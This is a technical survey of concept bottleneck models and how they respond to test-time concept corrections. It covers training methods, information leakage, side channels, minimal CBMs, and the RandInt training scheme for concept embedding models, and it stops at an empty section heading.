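# Training concept-based models to respond to test-time corrections: random interventions, their successors and their limits

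## Concept bottleneck models and how users correct them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two stages. It first predicts a list of human-readable properties, called concepts, from an input such as a photograph, and then predicts a label from those concepts alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "black wing" and "hooked beak", and the label would be the species. Since the input affects the label only through the concepts, a person who notices a wrong concept can overwrite it and get a new label. Researchers call this an intervention, or a correction.

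Early versions of the idea, around 2009, recognised faces and identified animals, but networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method that resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adds a training loss that pushes each unit to match its concept. This requires a training set in which every image has concept labels as well as a final label. The paper's novelty was mostly its study of corrections.

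Let $x$ be the photograph, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ its true concept values, each 0 or 1, and $y$ its true species. The concept encoder $g$ turns the photograph into predicted concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the label predictor $f$ turns those into a predicted species, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. Suppose the photograph shows a black tern, a bird with black wings, and that $g$ gives "black wing" a probability of 0.1 and "grey wing" 0.8.

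Two losses measure the errors in this prediction. The concept loss $L_C$ compares $\hat{c}$ with $c$, usually by cross-entropy. A concept that is present but has predicted probability 0.1 adds $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to this loss, while a prediction of 0.9 would add about 0.1. The task loss $L_Y$ does the same for the label, so it is large when $f$ gives "black tern" a low probability.

### Three ways to train the two parts

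Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, and the important difference between them is what $f$ receives as input while it learns.

In independent training, the developer fits $g$ to predict the concepts $c$ from $x$, separately fits $f$ to predict $y$ from the true concepts, and then joins the two. For the tern photograph, $f$ trains on "black wing = 1" regardless of what $g$ predicts.

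In sequential training, the developer first trains $g$ as before, then freezes it and trains $f$ on the concepts $g$ **predicts**. The training input for the tern is now 0.1 (or whatever $g$ produces), so $f$ can adapt to the typical mistakes of $g$.

Joint training also gives $f$ predicted concepts, but it trains both parts at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, so the task loss changes $g$ too. If shifting the "black wing" value slightly helps $f$ predict the species, training will shift it, even when the shift has nothing to do with wings. The extra information this adds to the concept values is called leakage. A larger $\lambda$ penalises such shifts more strongly. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network, while as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the method approaches sequential training.

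Independent training has an obvious drawback, which *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes as a train-test mismatch: $f$ learns on clean concepts and then has to work with noisy ones. But sequential and joint training do not abolish the mismatch. They move it to the moment of correction, when true values reach an $f$ that has only ever had predicted ones. And if the user corrects three concepts out of a hundred, $f$ receives a mixture of true and predicted values, which none of the three methods supplies in training. (RandInt, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Concept Embedding Models*, supplies such mixtures at random.)

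### Carrying out a correction

Take first a model that stores each concept as a probability between 0 and 1. A birder looks at the tern photograph and sees that the wings are black. The correction then runs as follows:

1. The model computes $\hat{c} = g(x)$, with 0.1 for "black wing" and 0.8 for "grey wing".
2. The birder's answer replaces the stored values: "black wing" becomes 1 and "grey wing" becomes 0. Every other concept keeps its predicted value.
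3. The model runs $f$ again on the edited list. It does not run $g$ again.

How much a correction affects the label depends on $f$. If $f$ is a single linear layer, as in Koh and colleagues' bird model, it gives each species $m$ a score $\sum_j W_{mj}\hat{c}_j + b_m$. Correcting concept $j$ changes that score by $W_{mj}(c_j - \hat{c}_j)$. In this example, correcting both wing colours changes it by $0.9$ times the weight for black wings minus $0.8$ times the weight for grey ones. For the black tern to move ahead of a grey-winged species, the correction must raise its score relative to the other species' score by more than the gap between them. If the two species have about the same weights on wing colour, even an accurate correction barely changes that gap.

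Many CBMs instead store a logit, a real number $\ell$ that the sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts into a probability. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to a logit of about −2.2. The birder's certainty corresponds to no finite logit, because $\sigma(\ell)$ approaches 1 as $\ell$ grows but never reaches it. Whoever implements the correction therefore has to choose a finite logit to represent certainty.

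Koh and colleagues set the logit of a true concept to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training set, and the logit of a false one to the 5th percentile. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) adopts the same rule and explains that staying inside the observed range avoids giving $f$ a value unlike those it was trained on. If the 95th percentile for "black wing" is 1.5, the birder's certainty enters the model as a probability of 0.82. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead use the logits of $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues formally that the model itself does not determine which value to use, because training teaches a map from the stored value to the concept and nothing in the model defines the map back.

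The percentile rule can also fail for rare concepts. Koh and colleagues kept any bird attribute that at least 10 of their 200 species have. An attribute that only 10 species have is true of roughly 5% of the images, so the 95th percentile of its logits falls near the border between images with and without it. A correction meant as "certainly true" would then give the model a nearly borderline value.

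### The first correction experiments

Koh and colleagues tested this on two datasets. The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) data contain 36,369 X-ray observations of knees from 4,172 patients. The task is to predict a four-level grade of arthritis severity, and the concepts are 10 graded clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The researchers treated this as regression, so a correction replaces the predicted value with the radiologist's. They used a small three-layer network for $f$.

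The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 binary concepts left after preprocessing. Many concepts are alternative answers to one question, such as "black wing" and "red wing" for wing color, so users of the dataset sort them into 28 groups and correct a whole group at once, as the birder did above. The original labels came from individual crowdworkers and were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crow photographs are labeled "black wing", for example, every crow photograph gets that label.

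Before any correction, the models compared as follows.

| Training method | Input to $f$ in training | OAI task error (RMSE) | CUB task error | CUB concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | predicted concepts | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | predicted concepts | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 0.441 | 0.175 | – |

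A concept error of 0.034 over 112 concepts means nearly four mistakes per photograph on average. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a single wrong concept raised the task error on CUB by 25%.

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert with an oracle that supplied the true concept values from the dataset. On the X-rays, they corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with those whose correction had helped most on held-out data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected groups of concepts in random order, and accuracy didn't rise much until they had corrected several groups.

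On both datasets, how much corrections helped depended on how the model was trained. With all ten X-ray concepts corrected, the independent model did best, although it had been slightly worse than the sequential and joint models with none corrected. The difference was larger on CUB, where corrections helped the independent model most and did not improve the joint model at all, even though the joint model had the lowest concept and task errors of the three.

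The percentile rule seems to cause part of the trouble. Koh and colleagues retrained the joint bird model with $f$ connected to probabilities instead of logits, so that a correction could set a concept to 0 or 1. Corrections then worked better, but the uncorrected error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. In a joint X-ray model with a very small concept weight ($\lambda = 0.01$), replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly *increased* the error.

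When the researchers replaced the three-layer $f$ of the X-ray models with a linear one, accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together do not determine how well corrections will work, and left open what does.

Later experiments have only partly answered that question. Shin and colleagues confirmed that corrections generally work best after independent training. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with expert labels, they found that corrections raised the average error of sequential and joint models, regardless of how the concepts were chosen. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) compared two logit models with equally powerful encoders but label predictors of different capacity. Random corrections improved the model with the higher-capacity predictor and harmed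 the other, whose concept values also carried more information about other concepts. This is consistent with the disadvantage Koh and colleagues saw in linear models, but this extra information can't fully explain it. They also saw the disadvantage in independent training, where $g$ never depends on $f$ and the concept values are therefore identical whichever $f$ the developer attaches. Severity may simply not be a linear function of the clinical signs, and noise in the predicted signs may hide this until corrections remove it.

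Koh and colleagues call the CUB results optimistic because the simulated expert never errs and every bird of a species shares the same concepts. But the correction procedure in their appendix can also make results look worse, because it set the concepts for any bird part that wasn't visible to 0. A tern with hidden wings, for example, would be marked as not having black wings. Shin and colleagues tested this procedure on photographs where the model already had every concept right. Corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. A disappointing result on CUB may therefore reflect the correction procedure as much as the model.

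### Intervention curves and incomplete concept sets

The standard plot for such experiments is the intervention curve, which shows task accuracy or error against the number of corrected concepts or groups. The left end shows the model's performance with no corrections, and the right end shows it with every concept corrected. The shape in between depends on which concepts are corrected first, so each curve is specific to a policy for choosing them. The curve is also an average over test inputs, so it can improve at every step even when corrections spoil the prediction on a fair number of individual photographs.

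The error that remains after every concept is corrected depends heavily on the dataset. Shin and colleagues report that it fell to 0% on CUB but stayed around 29% on SkinCon. In synthetic data, they could control the cause by hiding relevant concepts from the model. Full correction brought the error to zero when every relevant concept was available, but left about 13% when half were hidden.

A concept set like this is incomplete because it lacks some of the information needed to predict the label. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines incompleteness as $H(Y \mid C) > 0$, meaning that some uncertainty about the label remains when all the true concepts are known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a slightly different condition, $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$,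 meaning that the input still carries information about the label once the concepts are known. Random noise in the labels can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the second, because the input carries no information about the noise. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incompleteness is normal outside benchmarks, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need.

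CUB, by contrast, is usually considered complete, largely because of majority voting. Voting gives all photographs of a species the same concept profile, so an expert who supplies the full profile has more or less identified the species. To study the harder case of an incomplete concept set, researchers remove concepts. The CUB-Incomplete task in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) keeps a random quarter of the concept groups, which leaves 7 groups and 22 concepts.

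The other common test bed is CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 binary attributes per image. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues built an incomplete task from it by taking the eight most evenly balanced attributes and making each of their $2^8 = 256$ combinations a class. The model gets concept labels for only six of the eight. Even after a user corrects all six, those concepts leave four classes possible.

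When the concept set is incomplete, a strict bottleneck loses accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga shows on CUB that models which limit the information passing to $f$, including independent ones, lose more accuracy as the concept set shrinks. The developer can instead add a side channel that lets other information from the input reach $f$. But Koh and colleagues had already noted that this channel may carry its own version of the concept the user is trying to correct.

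### Responsive models and reliable corrections

A model is responsive if its label prediction changes substantially, for better or worse, when someone changes its concept values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for responsiveness by writing in true values and then false ones. A model that really uses its concepts should improve with true values and get worse with false ones. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues found that corrections hardly improved hybrid CBMs, which add unlabelled units to the bottleneck as a side channel. Deliberate errors also did not degrade these models the way they degraded other models.

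Reliability is about whether *true* corrections help, or at least do no harm. Verghese and colleagues give a definition that makes this measurable. Let $\mathcal{R}_S$ be the expected task loss after the user has corrected the concepts in some set $S$, and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ the expected loss with no corrections. The harm from correcting $S$ is then

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

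and a correction is harmful if $\eta(S) > 0$. When $S$ contains every concept they speak of endpoint harm, and otherwise of partial harm. Imagine a bird model with an average loss of 0.5 before correction, 0.7 after the user fixes only the wing colour, and 0.1 after the user fixes everything. Its endpoint harm is −0.4, a large improvement, while its partial harm for wing colour is +0.2. That model is very responsive, and a birder with time for one question would be better off leaving it alone.

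Neither property implies the other. A model that ignores its concepts has $\eta(S) = 0$ for every $S$, so it is perfectly safe to correct by this definition, even though corrections have no effect. Full reliability also requires more than $\eta(S) \le 0$ for every set of concepts, because $\eta$ averages over inputs. A radiologist who corrects two signs on one X-ray needs those corrections to help on that X-ray, and an average over eleven thousand test images doesn't guarantee that they will.

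## Why a model may ignore a corrected concept

Koh and colleagues left open why corrections did not help their joint bird model. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, starting with two short papers in 2021. The explanations concern different parts of the model, so removing one cause can easily leave the others in place.

### A side channel already determines the label

A hypothetical model uses one concept, $c$, for "black wing" and one side-channel value, $z$, to decide whether a photograph shows a black tern. The network computes $z$ from the photograph, and no label specifies what $z$ means. After training, the label logit is $c + 4z - 2.5$.

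A photograph taken against the light gives $c = 0$ and $z = 0$, so the logit is −2.5 and the model assigns "black tern" a probability of 0.08. The birder corrects $c$ to 1, but the model does not recompute $z$, so the logit rises only to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18. A model with no side channel and the logit $5c - 2.5$ also assigns a probability of 0.08 at first, but the same correction raises it to 0.92.

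If $z$ is a second copy of the predicted wing colour, then $z = c$ on every photograph and $c + 4z = 5c$, so these two models make the same predictions before a correction. Their predictions can differ only after a correction changes $c$ and leaves $z$ as it was.

A model with a side channel can still respond to corrections. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez gave a bird model 100 unlabelled binary values beside its concepts and trained it on only some of the concept groups. Corrections helped less with one or two groups, but with more groups they soon worked as well as in a model trained on every group. On hospital records, the correction curves coincided completely. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) nevertheless cites this work for the claim that side channels sacrifice the ability to correct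 a model.

The training loss probably explains why the side channel did so little damage. Havasi and colleagues trained the label predictor on the *true* concepts together with $z$, so using a copy of the wing colour in $z$ instead of the clean value in $c$ gave it no advantage. They also proposed a completeness score to measure how much a side channel could contribute. The score is the information the concepts carry about the label, divided by the information the concepts and the input carry together, so a score of 1 means that a side channel can't add any information about the label.

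A side channel can also make a correction create new errors, which is worse than muting it. Verghese and colleagues prove that when a concept is corrected but the side channel keeps its old value, the model's errors can move rather than disappear, because the label predictor uses the two values in combination.

### The correction overwrites useful information

Concept values can also contain extra information, which a correction deletes. Joint training encourages this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of it using mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the value the model stores for it, and $Y$ the label.

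Inter-concept leakage means that

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

Leakage occurs when the stored value for "black wing" contains more information about another concept, such as "hooked beak", than the true answer about the wing would. Some overlap is legitimate, since birds with black wings often have black tails, so only the excess counts as leakage.

Task leakage means that

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

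so the stored value for "black wing" tells you more about the species than knowing the wing's true colour would.

Stored values are usually continuous, so these quantities have to be estimated. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such measure. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder test, which takes the model's accuracy with predicted concepts and subtracts the best accuracy achievable with the true ones. Any surplus is leakage, unless the model has a side channel, which can legitimately exceed that limit. The test misses leaked information that the label predictor doesn't use, but such information hardly matters for explaining failed corrections.

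Havasi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so these two concepts can't distinguish them. But a jointly trained encoder can learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can learn to compare the two scores. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets 0.93 for "fur" and 0.96 for "tail". If a user confirms that the animal has fur, that score becomes 1, which is higher than the score for "tail", so the model predicts "cat". If the user also confirms the tail, both scores are 1 and no longer distinguish a cat from a dog.

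Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found evidence of such leakage in the knee X-ray data. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical signs in the bottleneck and compared them with a "concept oracle" that predicts severity from the true value of that sign. If the bottleneck worked, no model should have beaten the oracle by much. Depending on the sign, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the joint model's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as its error with all ten signs (0.42). The researchers concluded that there was no concept bottleneck.

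They recommended independent training, which came much closer to the oracle. But their results also show that correcting an independently trained model can increase its error. The independent model and the oracle share the same label predictor, which receives the predicted sign in the independent model and the true sign in the oracle. The oracle's error is therefore the error the independent model would have after a user corrected its only concept. For six of the ten signs, that error is higher than the uncorrected one (0.62 against 0.58 for the first sign, for example), and it is lower for only two. The differences are small, but the independent model's encoder was trained without the severity grades, so joint training can't be the whole source of leakage.

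Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explained how this can happen in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values are useless for any task. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. It reached 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

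The predicted probability for the concept "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. Sevens and zeros lie at different distances from that boundary, so the probability also carries information about which digit the image shows. Even concepts defined by random cuts through the input space leaked information this way, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts. This explanation fits the X-ray result, because the predicted value for one sign can also reflect how damaged the whole knee looks.

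Leakage gets much worse when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two of them are true. They then trained a joint model on only two of the concepts and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The true values of those two concepts alone give an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its scores for the two concepts must also have carried nearly all the information it needed about the third.

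If a user corrects both concepts in that model, the label predictor receives one of four combinations of true and false. No function of those combinations can score above 0.875 at ranking examples, so correcting both concepts must make this model worse, however its label predictor works.

Two remedies failed in the same paper. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't stop the other units from encoding information beyond their own concepts, and the new unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept. Removing the correlations between concept representations also failed, because uncorrelated values can still share information.

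Havasi and colleagues then measured how leakage affects corrections. They compared soft models, whose label predictor receives probabilities, with hard models, whose label predictor receives only 0s and 1s. A hard model samples sets of binary concepts from the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting label predictions. Its label predictor trains on true concepts, as in independent training. The results on the bird data are below. Concept accuracy means getting all 112 concepts right at once.

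| Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | better |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | worse |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% | worse |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% | worse |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | better |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | better |

The joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ almost never predicts a full set of concepts correctly, yet it predicts the right species four times out of five. Corrections produced the same pattern in a second task, predicting a hospital warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The concepts determine the label in both tasks, so a missing concept can't explain why corrections failed.

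The comparison between soft and hard models on birds isn't quite fair, since the soft models had a linear label predictor and the hard ones a two-layer network. Koh and colleagues had already seen linear predictors respond less well to corrections on X-rays. Comparing the independent and sequential soft models is cleaner, because both have a linear label predictor and an encoder trained only on concepts. They differ only in whether the label predictor was trained on true or predicted concept values.

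### The corrected value lies outside the training range

That contrast has a second possible explanation: a label predictor trained on predicted probabilities may never have received a concept value of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose "black wing" varied only between 0.05 and 0.85 in its training data. Even if those probabilities leaked nothing, the training data wouldn't determine what the predictor does at 1. A linear predictor extends its straight line, but a nonlinear one might change its output sharply or, if it had flattened out by 0.85, not at all.

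The problem is worse with logits, which have no natural value for certainty. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, uses Bayes' rule to show that finding the stored value for "this concept is present" requires knowing how the stored values are distributed. The usual procedure, inverting the sigmoid, ignores that distribution. Suppose the logits cluster around 2 for photographs with black wings and around −3 for the rest. If an implementer writes in 6 to express near-certainty, a linear label predictor counts the wing three times as heavily as it does for a typical black-winged bird.

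Koh and colleagues' percentile rule avoids such outliers, but it chooses each concept's value separately. A user who corrects ten concepts sets all ten to extreme values at once, and perhaps no training photograph had that combination.

It is hard to say how much of the damage in the bird experiments came from unfamiliar values and how much from overwritten information. Independent training gives the label predictor familiar values and also prevents it from learning from leaked information, so the method's success doesn't separate the two causes.

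### Correlated concepts keep their old values

Sometimes the label predictor uses a correction properly, but the label still doesn't change. Suppose the concepts black wing, black crown, black breast and black bill each count towards "black tern" with a weight of 2. Glare in the photograph has pushed all four down to 0.1, and a grey-winged species leads by 5 points. Correcting the wing adds $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ points. The other three concepts stay at 0.1, although anyone who knew that the wing was black and that glare had caused the mistake would doubt those values too. The tern takes the lead only after the third correction.

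This may be part of why Koh and colleagues' bird curves rose so little until they had corrected several groups. A standard encoder predicts each concept separately from the image, so it cannot revise one concept based on another. It can even give substantial probability to both "fur" and "scales" on the same animal.

Kalampalikis and colleagues describe an extreme case, a clothing model in which the concept "Clothes" affects the label only through a more specific concept, "Tops". A standard correction to "Clothes" leaves "Tops" unchanged, so it has no effect on the label. Their model can also pass the correction on to "Tops", which then changes the label.

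The autoregressive model in the table above deals with the problem by predicting concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts before it. A correction then changes the later predictions directly, and a reweighting of the sampled concept sets lets it affect earlier ones as well. That model responded best to corrections on both of Havasi and colleagues' tasks, which is what one would expect if stale neighbours were holding the others back. (Later methods that update correlated concepts come up in the section on learned correction sequences.)

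### The training loss never rewards a correction

Leaked information and side channels can let a model ignore its concepts, but whether it does depends on what the label predictor learns. The standard joint loss, $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, evaluates that predictor only on the encoder's own output, so training never tests whether changing a concept improves the label prediction.

In the tern model, this loss doesn't determine how the weight of 5 is divided between $c$ and $z$. As long as $z$ copies $c$, the logits $5c - 2.5$ and $c + 4z - 2.5$ have the same loss on every photograph, as does any other split. The split therefore depends on something unrelated to corrections. A common penalty on the squared size of the weights would favour an even split, $2.5c + 2.5z - 2.5$, and correcting $c$ would then take the probability to 0.5. If $z$ were slightly more accurate than $c$, which is plausible because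 no concept loss constrains it, more of the weight would shift to $z$.

Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments support this diagnosis. He trained a bird model with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units, once with the usual loss and once with an added loss on the label predicted after all concepts have been corrected. For each species, he counted how many of the five inputs with the largest weights matched those of an independently trained model, which has no side channel. On average, about two of the five matched with the usual loss and 4.3 with the added loss, close to the 4.5 shared by two independently trained models with different random seeds. The added loss also made the model respond well to corrections, even though it still had all 500 unlabelled units.

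So a leaky model can be correctable, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless. His result also explains why hybrid models trained on the joint loss barely respond to corrections, while Havasi and colleagues' side-channel model responds well. Only the side-channel model was trained with a loss in which the label predictor received true concepts as input.

### Minimal concept bottleneck models

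Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem one step earlier, to the concept loss. That loss trains the stored value for "black wing" to predict whether the wing is black, but it doesn't penalize any other information the value contains. At worst, the stored value could encode the whole photograph and still have a perfect concept loss. They conclude that standard training never imposed a bottleneck, so leakage is to be expected.

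In their terms, the stored value is *sufficient* for the concept, because it contains everything about it, but it isn't *minimal*. A minimal value would satisfy

$$I(\hat{C}_j; X \mid C_j) = 0,$$

which says that once you know whether the wing is black, the stored value tells you nothing more about the photograph.

Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_Y + \beta L_C + \gamma \sum_j (\hat{c}_j - t_j)^2.$$

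For a yes-or-no concept, the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If two photographs both show black wings, the penalty pulls both stored values towards 3, which reduces any difference between them that could encode the species. Training also adds random noise to the stored values, which obscures small differences. A user corrects a concept by setting its stored value to 3 or −3, with no need for a percentile. The label predictor has been trained on values around those two points.

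The penalty can't fully achieve its aim when the encoder's prediction is uncertain. If a blurred photograph has a 60% chance of showing a black wing, the stored value with the lowest expected penalty is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times (-3) = 0.6$. That value still reflects how the photograph looks, just as the digit scores did in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues held back some attributes that affect the label and tested whether the stored values remove uncertainty about them beyond what the labelled concepts explain, and how much of it. They used two sets of simple artificial scenes (MPI3D and Shapes3D), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), bird photographs (CUB) and animal photographs (AwA2). They corrected concepts either in random order or starting with those the model was least confident about, and both orders led to the same conclusions.

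| Dataset | Leakage: ordinary CBM | Leakage: minimal CBM, weak to strong penalty | Task accuracy: ordinary CBM | Task accuracy: minimal CBM, strong penalty | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% to 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | minor for all models |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% to 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | minor for all models |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% to 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% | minimal CBM best |
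| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% to 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | minimal CBM best |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% to 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% | nearly the same for all models |

Where concepts were informative, the ordinary CBM's error could rise as more concepts were corrected. The minimal model did best with a weak or medium penalty, especially when only some concepts had been corrected. It beat both the autoregressive model and a related model that represents correlations between concepts. On AwA2, all the methods behaved almost identically, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's low leakage, consistent with their theory.

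The rest of the table fits it less well. The penalty removed leakage completely only on the two artificial datasets, where the labelled concepts carry so little information about the label that corrections hardly matter for any model. Accuracy fell there for the same reason, and Almudévar and colleagues argue that this isn't a flaw in the method, since the ordinary models were getting their accuracy from information outside the concepts. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, where the minimal model did respond better to corrections, measured leakage barely fell. With the weak penalty it went from 18.5% to 18.0% on CIFAR-10, and on CUB the change was smaller than the variation between training runs. The advantage on those two datasets may therefore come more from the fixed values of 3 and −3, which keep corrected values close to those the model saw in training, than from a tighter bottleneck.

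## RandInt: random corrections during training

The ordinary training loss doesn't measure how a label predictor performs on corrected concepts, so the most direct remedy is to correct some concepts during training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this in 2022 with RandInt, which overwrites a random selection of the predicted concepts with their true values at each training step. They designed it for a new kind of CBM, the concept embedding model (CEM), and it works less well in other models because of how a CEM stores a concept.

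### Two vectors for every concept

An ordinary CBM stores a single number for "black wing". A hybrid CBM also has unlabelled units, but these belong to no particular concept, so correcting "black wing" leaves them unchanged. A CEM gives each concept its own extra capacity by storing a vector of $m$ numbers for it, and correcting "black wing" changes the whole vector.

For each photograph, the model computes the label as follows:

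1. A backbone network turns the photograph into a hidden vector $h$.
2. For each concept $i$, two small layers turn $h$ into two vectors (embeddings), $\hat{c}_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for "absent". Each layer is a linear map followed by a leaky ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones.
3. A scoring function, which all concepts share, reads both vectors and returns the probability that the concept is present: $\hat{p}_i = \sigma(W_s[\hat{c}_i^+, \hat{c}_i^-] + b_s)$.
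4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability, starting from the "absent" vector and moving a fraction $\hat{p}_i$ of the way to the "present" one:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{c}_i^- + \hat{p}_i\,\big(\hat{c}_i^+ - \hat{c}_i^-\big).$$

5. The label predictor $f$, a single linear layer, receives the mixtures for all $k$ concepts, which makes $k \times m$ numbers.

With $m = 16$, as in the paper's image experiments, the 112 bird concepts take up 1,792 numbers and the six face concepts take up 96. Joint training minimises $L_Y + \alpha L_C$, where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$ in earlier models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 for birds and 1 for faces.

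When the birder corrects "black wing" from 0.1 to 1, the mixture changes from $0.1\hat{c}^+ + 0.9\hat{c}^-$ to $\hat{c}^+$ alone. This correction needs no percentile rule, because the mixing weight is a probability and 1 is a natural value for it. *Learning to Receive Help* points out that a scalar CBM that stores probabilities is the special case where $\hat{c}^+ = 1$ and $\hat{c}^- = 0$ for every photograph.

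In a CEM, both vectors depend on the photograph, so a correction selects a different vector but doesn't erase everything else the encoder has stored under "black wing". The new vector may also contain information about the bird's beak or species. This extra information lets a CEM stay accurate with an incomplete concept set, but it is also leakage by the definitions in the previous section. Several of the paper's results show how much information leaks.

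Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM with only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, and it reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for a CEM trained with all of them. Its accuracy before correction therefore hardly depends on which concepts have labels. They then trained linear classifiers to predict the 84 missing concepts from the embeddings. The classifiers were right 94.3% of the time on average, compared with 91.8% for classifiers trained on a hybrid CBM's bottleneck. The researchers count this as evidence that the embeddings are interpretable. Some of the classifiers' accuracy must reflect real correlations between bird features, but the experiment doesn't separate those from leakage.

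Their estimates of mutual information support the same conclusion. CEM embeddings kept gaining information about the photograph throughout training, whereas scalar CBMs tended to lose some of it.

### The random mask

RandInt changes only the mixing weights. During training, each concept's predicted probability gives way to the true value with probability $p_\text{int}$, independently of the other concepts:

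$$\hat{c}_i = \begin{cases} c_i\,\hat{c}_i^+ + (1-c_i)\,\hat{c}_i^- & \text{with probability } p_\text{int} \\ \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^- & \text{with probability } 1-p_\text{int}. \end{cases}$$

A training step looks like this:

```
for each batch of photographs x, concepts c and labels y:
    c_plus, c_minus = embed(x)              # two vectors per concept
    p_hat = score(c_plus, c_minus)          # one probability per concept
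    mask  = Bernoulli(p_int)                # 0 or 1, per photograph and concept
    p_mix = mask * c + (1 - mask) * p_hat
    c_hat = p_mix * c_plus + (1 - p_mix) * c_minus
    loss  = task_loss(y, f(c_hat)) + alpha * concept_loss(c, p_hat)
    update all weights to reduce loss
```

The concept loss still uses `p_hat`, so the encoder is still trained to predict a concept when a random correction replaces its prediction. After training, there is no random mask, and the model uses its own probabilities unless a user overrides one.

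The mask adds almost nothing to training time. The embeddings add more, but in the paper's image experiments an epoch of CEM training took less than 10% longer than an epoch of ordinary CBM training.

The code released by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues controls RandInt with a single argument, `training_intervention_prob`, which defaults to the published value of 0.25. The concept-loss weight defaults to 0.01, so a CEM trained with the package defaults has a much weaker concept loss than those in the published image experiments, which used weights of 5 and 1.

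### How a random correction changes what the vectors learn

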